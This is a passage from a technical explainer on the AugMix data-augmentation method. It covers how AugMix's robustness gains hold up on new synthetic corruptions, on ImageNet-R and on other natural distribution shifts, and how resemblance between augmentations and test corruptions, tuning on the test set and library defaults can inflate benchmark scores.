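| Blue noise | 68.6 | 43.2 | 25.4 |
| Single-frequency waves | 79.0 | 67.4 | 11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 76.3 | 8.4 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 39.2 | 3.6 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 46.1 | 3.3 |
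| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 32.4 | 1.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 76.4 | 0.3 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 32.3 | 0.1 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 72.2 | −0.5 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 38.8 | −1.3 |

Nearly half of AugMix's total gain comes from blue noise. Mintun and colleagues concede that this corruption is conceptually close to impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, and that their measure may have failed when it selected blue noise. Impulse noise adds bright pixels and their blue noise adds dark ones, which may have been enough to make the two look unrelated.

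They therefore also calculated the averages without blue noise and the checkerboard. AugMix then has an error of 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline, a gain of only 3.1 points. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian show almost no gain. They chose to exclude these two corruptions after seeing the results, which is a reason for caution, but excluding the checkerboard hardly matters for AugMix, since dropping blue noise alone would leave a gain of about 3.0 points.

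Most of the remaining improvement comes from the two wave patterns. This agrees with the Fourier tests in the AugMix paper, where AugMix made networks much less sensitive to fine stripes. On the six corruptions other than blue noise, the waves and the checkerboard, AugMix improves on standard training by an average of 0.7 points.

The CIFAR-10 results are much more encouraging. AugMix reduces the error on nine of the ten new corruptions, and the exception is again brown noise. Excluding blue noise, the gain is still 8.7 points. On inverse sparkles, where the ImageNet network gained almost nothing, the gain is 13.0 points. Users with small images therefore have more reason than users with large ones to expect AugMix to help against unfamiliar corruptions.

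### Is resemblance a form of cheating?

Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an augmentation that resembles a test corruption as carefully as one that is identical to it. Li and colleagues go further in a passing summary in *LAION-C*, saying that the augmentations work well only because they are similar to ImageNet-C. Mintun's experiments don't support "only", since AugMix kept 60% of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar and 70% on CIFAR-10-C-bar. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) says more cautiously that training on augmentations can lead to overfitting to specific types of corruption.

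The stricter view would exclude every operation that resembles a test corruption. If augmentation helps with a corruption by resembling it, this rule would remove most of the ways augmentation can work. A method that did well under the rule would need some other mechanism.

Whether the resemblance is a flaw also depends on why it is there. Hendrycks and colleagues took the operations from AutoAugment, whose search optimized accuracy on clean images, and dropped those closest to the test corruptions. Nothing suggests that they picked the rest to imitate blur. Blur is also common in real photographs, so protection against it is useful even if accidental. But the resemblance weakens the general claim about "unforeseen corruptions". AugMix's score on ImageNet-C is a reasonable guide to how it handles camera shake or poor focus, but is likely to be too optimistic for damage unlike anything in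 ImageNet-C.

The comparison between methods also partly favours AugMix. Mintun and colleagues observe that broad schemes generalise better than narrow ones, and the narrowest method in the table, Patch Gaussian, keeps the least of its gain. A scheme that produces many kinds of change is more likely to come close to a new corruption. They count Stylized ImageNet among the broad schemes, but it keeps only a third of its gain. They suggest that it mainly changes texture and so helps mostly with fine patterns, which are rarer in the new set. The kinds of damage a scheme can imitate seem to be a better measure of its breadth than how varied its images look.

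### Tuning on the test

Test corruptions can influence a method without appearing in any training image. If researchers try several settings and keep the one with the best ImageNet-C score, they have used the test to design the method.

Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-C to test how sensitive AugMix is to its settings. They also adjusted a competing method this way, and reported that changing the balance between style and content in Stylized ImageNet improved its mCE by 0.6 points. They don't specify which images they used to choose among the 30 settings for Patch Uniform. The baselines therefore had some of the same help as AugMix, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the scores more independent of the test.

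The effect is probably small compared with the 12.2-point gain. Runs by Mintun and colleagues suggest that AugMix's mCE varies by about 0.9 points between identical runs. If someone tried ten equally good settings and reported the best result, it would look about 1.4 points better than the average by luck alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that changing the settings made little difference, so there was little real improvement to select for. Earlier choices, such as which ideas to keep while developing the method, could have had a larger effect, but there is no published record from which to estimate it.

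Tuning on the four corruptions supplied with the benchmark for that purpose would have avoided using test images directly, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the test corruptions to show whether a method generalises. A setting that works on the tuning corruptions will tend to work on ImageNet-C for the same reasons.

Mintun and colleagues recommend thinking of the operations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny, with about ten operations and 15 corruptions, and so little data would ordinarily call for a separate tuning set. They propose splitting the corruptions so that the tuning set and the final test set are dissimilar.

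Some papers still tune on part of the benchmark. *Uniformity First* (2025), which adapts image-and-text models to corrupted images during use, chose its settings on brightness, defocus blur, elastic distortion and Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C, then applied those settings to the remaining corruptions. It also tested on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions played no part in the tuning.

### Library defaults that undo the rule

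Anyone who uses a ready-made version of AugMix may break the exclusion rule without noticing. According to PyTorch's documentation, torchvision's `all_ops` setting is on by default and restores brightness, contrast, color and sharpness. The source code confirms this. The setting adds those four operations to a basic list of nine, but it does not add Cutout.

If a program draws chains of one to three operations from a list of 13, about 87% of the augmented copies contain at least one of the four additions, and about 62% contain contrast or brightness, which share their names with test corruptions. The default strength changes brightness or contrast by at most 20%, and one draw in three changes nothing. The network still trains on milder forms of two test corruptions, so its ImageNet-C score isn't comparable with the published ones. Setting `all_ops` to false restores the original list.

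Keras' AugMix layer has the same option with the same default. It also applies the same chains to every image in a batch, which reduces the variety. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, 100 passes would still produce about 39,000 different alterations, far more than the roughly 1,000 that were enough in Mintun and colleagues' experiment.

MosaicML's Composer offers three sets of augmentations. The "safe" set leaves out color, contrast, brightness and sharpness, so it contains the nine operations from the paper. The "original" set has all 13 and implements the extra four as in the original code. The default set, "all", also has 13, and MosaicML warns that it is incompatible with testing on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Someone who reads only the reference page for the Composer class could easily miss this incompatibility, because that page describes "all" as the augmentations from the paper.

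These defaults are reasonable for someone who only wants a robust classifier. Changes in brightness and contrast are among the most common differences between photographs, and the only reason to exclude them from training is to keep the measurement valid when the network is evaluated on the test corruptions.

### Models trained on web images

A researcher can check AugMix's nine operations against the test corruptions, but nobody can do this for two billion images from the web. Even ImageNet contained some of the test corruptions, since its photographs are JPEG files and some are blurred or foggy, but a web collection contains far more such images.

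Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unseen corruptions, and part of their evidence is model scores. Modern models have similarly high accuracies on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their accuracies vary widely on LAION-C, whose distortions include mosaics of small pictures and images rebuilt from bent vertical lines. High scores alone don't show that models saw the ImageNet-C corruptions in training, because a robust model would also score well.

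Their own results are consistent with that explanation. On LAION-C, the best model in the study, EVA-G, was 67.5% accurate, compared with 55.2% for the best human observer and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. EVA-G's training data is unlikely to have included these distortions, so its robustness can't all come from training on them. Li and colleagues call this reassuring, although they suspect that the models also use clues in the background when stickers or shapes hide the object.

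The older benchmark, ImageNet-C, is still a fair first guide to how models rank, even for web-trained models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with those on LAION-C. If there are no ties, this means that about 83% of model pairs rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

The corruptions can still harm models that have been exposed to similar images. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, whose training images came from the web, at severity 3 and above, and shot noise did so at severity 4 and above. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues in which CLIP's representations of images moved closer together as corruption increased, making different classes harder to tell apart. It also cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, who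 found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on network design.

For AugMix, this matters most when someone applies it to a model already trained on web images. Even if contrast is left out of the augmentations, the model may already have seen low-contrast pictures before the test. Researchers can still measure what AugMix adds by training the same model further with and without it, but the score no longer shows how the model handles corruptions it has never seen.

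## Results on ImageNet-R and other natural shifts

Every test so far has used photographs damaged by a known formula. In use, a classifier may also receive images that differ from its training photographs in ways no formula describes, such as a cartoon, a picture from another country or an object in an unusual position. Such a change is called a natural distribution shift if the test images are unmodified. ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions, is the best-known natural shift on which researchers have tested AugMix.

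### Collecting ImageNet-R

The original ImageNet's labellers had instructions to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues instead collected artworks and other renditions, searching mainly on Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Paid workers selected the images that showed the named object, and graduate students rechecked the labels. The team also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates, black images and one wrongly collected class.

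The 30,000 images cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues chose classes with many renditions, such as strawberries, and left out a few, such as triceratops, that already have many renditions in ImageNet. They also wanted classes that are easy to tell apart, because with all 1,000 the workers would have had to distinguish a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.

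Corruptions degrade the pixels of a photograph but leave the object, its pose and its background in place. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as an embroidered goldfish, which has the outline of a goldfish but the texture of thread. Such images are hard for networks trained on ImageNet, which rely heavily on texture. People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. None of AugMix's operations turns a photograph into a drawing, although posterize flattens the shading.

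### Error rates on ImageNet-R

The next table lists the error on ImageNet-R, the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and the gap between the two. All the networks are ResNet-50s except the two larger ones.

| Network or training method | Ordinary error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
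| CBAM | 7.0 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.1 | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

ImageNet-21K pretraining first trains the network on about 14 million labelled images, roughly ten times as many as usual. CBAM adds self-attention, which helps a network relate distant parts of an image.

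AugMix lowers the error on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points, though the network still misclassifies almost six out of ten images. Switching to a ResNet-152 helps about as much, but that network has more than twice as many parameters and so needs more compute to run.

Stylized ImageNet beats AugMix on ImageNet-R by 0.4 points, or 120 images. It has an advantage because the test includes real paintings, and Stylized ImageNet repaints training photographs in the styles of artworks. AugMix does almost as well without using any artwork in training.

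### Accuracy or robustness?

A network that recognises objects better in general will usually recognise more of them in drawings too. AugMix lowers the ordinary error from 7.9% to 7.1%, so some of its 5.0-point gain on ImageNet-R may come from better general accuracy. Subtracting the ordinary error from the ImageNet-R error leaves a gap of 56.0 points without AugMix and 51.8 with it, which suggests that 4.2 of the 5.0 points come from robustness.

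However, the gap is an unreliable measure. Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table only because it makes the network much worse on ordinary photographs. A network that guessed at random would have no gap. The gap also tends to narrow as ordinary networks become more accurate, as it does here with ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

A better comparison is with networks that have nearly the same ordinary error as AugMix. ResNet-101, the pretrained ResNet-50 and the ResNet-50 with CBAM are all at 7.0% or 7.1%, and AugMix beats them on ImageNet-R by 1.8, 3.9 and 4.3 points respectively. AugMix therefore seems to make a network more robust to renditions, but the comparison with ResNet-101 suggests that well over half of the 5.0 points could come from better general accuracy. This estimate is rough because a difference of 0.1 points in ordinary error is only about ten images.

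The evidence is much clearer for DeepAugment combined with AugMix. Its error on ordinary images is slightly higher than the standard network's, but its error on renditions is 10.7 points lower, so general accuracy can't explain any of that improvement.

### What DeepAugment adds

DeepAugment passes each training image through a network designed to compress images or increase their resolution, while randomly altering the network's weights and activations. The output still shows the same object, with unusual distortions of colour and texture. The classifier trains on both the distorted images and the originals.

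The distortions don't depend on what the image-processing networks have learned. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also tried Noise2Net, which uses small, untrained networks with random weights, and got an error of 57.6% on ImageNet-R. Using the trained and untrained networks together lowered the error to 56.0%.

DeepAugment and AugMix seem to help in largely different ways. DeepAugment alone lowers the error on renditions by 6.1 points and AugMix alone by 5.0, while using both lowers it by 10.7, almost the sum. The combination also lowers the error of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

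It is unclear whether the combined networks used the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues describe AugMix only as a random composition of simple operations and don't mention the loss. The network trained with AugMix alone probably used it, because its mCE and clean error match those of the released AugMix model. According to a copy of the released code's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the standard training command for ResNet-50 leaves the loss on. The 5.0-point gain therefore probably comes from the full method, including the loss, but no experiment measures how much chain mixing or the loss contributes on renditions.

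### Real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also tested whether gains on synthetic blur carry over to real blur. They searched Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The table compares the error on these photographs with the average error on the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Network or training method | Clean error on ImageNet (%) | Synthetic blur error (%) | Real blur error (%) |
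|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| CBAM | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |

The networks rank in nearly the same order on real blur as on ImageNet-C's synthetic blur. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a useful stand-in for real corruption, at least for blur, the only kind they tested.

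AugMix lowers the error by 11 points on synthetic blur but by only 4.3 points on real blur. Pretraining keeps a much larger share of its gain, lowering the error by 6 points on synthetic blur and 3.9 on real blur. AugMix's lead over pretraining therefore shrinks from five points on synthetic blur to 0.4 points, or four photographs, on real blur.

Pretraining and AugMix also give almost the same clean error. AugMix's improvement on real blur could therefore come mostly from better general accuracy, and the test is too small to tell. As on ImageNet-R, the combination with DeepAugment is stronger evidence, because it is less accurate than the standard network on clean images but 7.0 points better on real blur.

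### Storefronts in other places and years

To test the effect of changes in time, place and equipment, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues used Google Street View photographs of storefronts, sorted into 20 types of business, such as bakeries and gyms. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set differed from the training images in only one of these conditions.

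| Training method | Same conditions | Old camera | 2018 | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 55.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 29.9 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.1 |

The figures are error rates in percent. Changing the camera or the year hardly affects the error, but it roughly doubles in France, where buildings and shop designs look different. AugMix is the only augmentation tested that improves on standard training, and it does so under all five conditions. It lowers the error in France by only 1.3 points, compared with 0.6 points under the training conditions. DeepAugment, which does better than AugMix on renditions, increases the error on storefronts.

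### Clothing seen differently

The clothing test, DeepFashion Remixed, varies how an item appears in the photograph. The training images show clothing at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these conditions. Because an image can contain several items, the score is mean average precision, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Test images | Standard | AugMix |
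|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Average of the eight changed conditions | 55.1 | 57.3 |
| Item appears smaller | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Item appears larger | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Item heavily hidden | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Item not worn by anyone | 50.5 | 57.3 |

AugMix raises the average score under changed conditions by 2.2 points, less than the 2.8 points it gains under the training conditions. It helps considerably with clothing that nobody is wearing, but not at all with items that appear smaller. No method did much better under changed conditions than its score under the training conditions would predict. A ResNet-152 performed about as well as AugMix.

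AugMix shifts, rotates and shears images only slightly, and none of its operations makes an object much smaller or shows it from another viewpoint. This may explain the uneven gains, though the experiment doesn't test that.

### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 misclassified. A standard ResNet-50 recognises 2.2% of them. AugMix raises this to 3.8%, and adding DeepAugment raises it to only 3.9%. ResNet-152 reaches 6.1% and pretraining on ImageNet-21K reaches 11.4%, so augmentation is among the less effective ways to improve accuracy on this dataset.

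Small gains on ImageNet-A are hard to interpret because of how its images were selected. Taori, Dave and colleagues found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary images perform almost at chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate networks, ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ordinary accuracy. AugMix's gain of 1.6 points is small enough that its higher ordinary accuracy could explain it.

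### The case against synthetic tests

Taori and colleagues challenged the assumption that better results on synthetic corruptions mean better results on real images. They compared 204 ImageNet networks, including one trained with AugMix, on synthetic and natural shifts. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original process; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and frames from two video collections.

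To separate robustness from general accuracy, they used 78 networks with standard training to predict a network's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a network's ordinary accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted images, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the predicted accuracy. The prediction is a straight line, fitted after converting each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$.

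Suppose standard networks with 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet typically reach 65.5% on ImageNetV2. A network with the same ImageNet accuracy that reaches 68% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 2.5 points. If it reaches only 65%, its effective robustness is −0.5 points, even if it beats many networks with lower ImageNet accuracy.

A network can have high effective robustness despite low accuracy on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ when a method is added to a particular network. A useful method should have positive effective and relative robustness.

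On ImageNetV2, AugMix has almost no effect beyond general accuracy:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 41.59 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.54 | 50.78 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 76.66 | 53.91 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 75.82 | 58.29 | −0.08 |

AugMix gains 9.2 points on corruptions and 0.24 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The 0.24-point gain may be due to chance, because other ResNet-50s that the study classes as standard can differ from one another by more than that. Three of them, for example, have an effective robustness of −0.56, −0.36 and 0.31. AugMix is more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the standard network, but nearly all of that improvement is predicted from its higher accuracy on the original ImageNet.

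Across the networks without standard training, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on natural shifts was only 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and about zero for ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues conclude that current methods offer little or no improvement on natural shifts, with training on larger and more varied datasets as the main exception.

The correlations with the video frames were noticeably higher, at 0.61 and 0.52. This may be because video frames often contain motion blur and compression damage, which are also in ImageNet-C. These correlations qualify the main conclusion, though Taori and colleagues note them in an appendix.

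### The reply and what remains in dispute

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues were responding to an early version of Taori and colleagues' study, which appeared in late 2019. They present the results on ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs as clear evidence against the idea that methods such as augmentation cannot help with natural shifts. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix does refute that idea, since one good counterexample is enough. But Taori and colleagues claimed only that such methods rarely help, and the storefront and clothing results support that claim.

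The two groups agree on the central measurement. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to the final version of their study and found an effective robustness of 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, and 11.2 for a ResNeXt-101. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R was 0.76 among methods other than adversarial training, but only 0.35 across all the non-standard networks.

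They disagree mostly about which natural shifts should count. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, so a method that reduces reliance on texture has little to correct. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also cite Engstrom and colleagues (2020), who estimate that most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 comes from a statistical bias in how its images were selected, and that correcting for this bias reduces the drop from between 11% and 14% to 3.6%. The weak result on ImageNetV2 still matters in practice, because many classifiers will regularly receive ordinary photographs from a new source but will never receive renditions such as embroidery.

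Mintun and colleagues suggest that perceptual similarity may explain the conflicting results. If a synthetic change resembles a real one, training that helps with one should help with the other, and the two groups used different sets of synthetic and real changes. This explanation fits several of the results. AugMix's overlaid images look somewhat like blur, and DeepAugment changes textures, as renditions do. Neither method reproduces the differences between North American and French shopfronts.

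The explanation is still a hypothesis, because Mintun and colleagues didn't test any real-world shifts. A proper test would measure the similarity first and then predict which methods help. Visible resemblance alone also doesn't account for two results with adversarial training. In the study by Taori and colleagues, one adversarially trained network was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same network without that training, although the tiny pixel changes used in the training look nothing like paintings. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested was 4.7 points worse than the standard one.

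### Renditions in web training data

The largest improvement on ImageNet-R came from additional training data. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images had an error of 24.2%, far lower than any augmentation method achieved in 2020. The same architecture had an error of 57.5% without this pretraining and 47.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix.

Instagram contains many drawings, paintings and toys, and nothing suggests that the dataset's makers removed them. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues therefore doubt that ImageNet-R shows the network trained on Instagram a new kind of image, and Taori and colleagues raise the same concern. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also point out that pretraining on ImageNet-21K barely helped, although it too used far more data than usual. Taori and colleagues found that some networks trained on 100 million Flickr images had almost no effective robustness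 on ImageNet-R, or even less than standard networks, so a large dataset is not enough by itself.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) directly tests how renditions in the training data affect CLIP. It compares a training set of only natural images from LAION with random LAION samples of the same size. An estimated 7.9% to 13.9% of the images in the random samples were renditions. If that share holds for the whole collection of about 200 million images, it contains about 16 to 28 million renditions, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet-R.

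CLIP did considerably worse on renditions when its training set contained only natural images. This held across training set sizes, and on both the standard test sets and versions the researchers had cleaned. They also trained CLIP on mixtures with a known number of renditions, and concluded that its performance on renditions depends largely on having seen renditions in training.

A high ImageNet-R score from a web-trained model is weak evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar style, because the model has had millions of drawings to learn from. It may still be very good at recognising drawings, which is useful in itself. The AugMix network trained only on ImageNet, whose collectors tried to exclude such images. Its 58.9% error is much higher, but for this network the test was still close to what ImageNet-R's makers intended.
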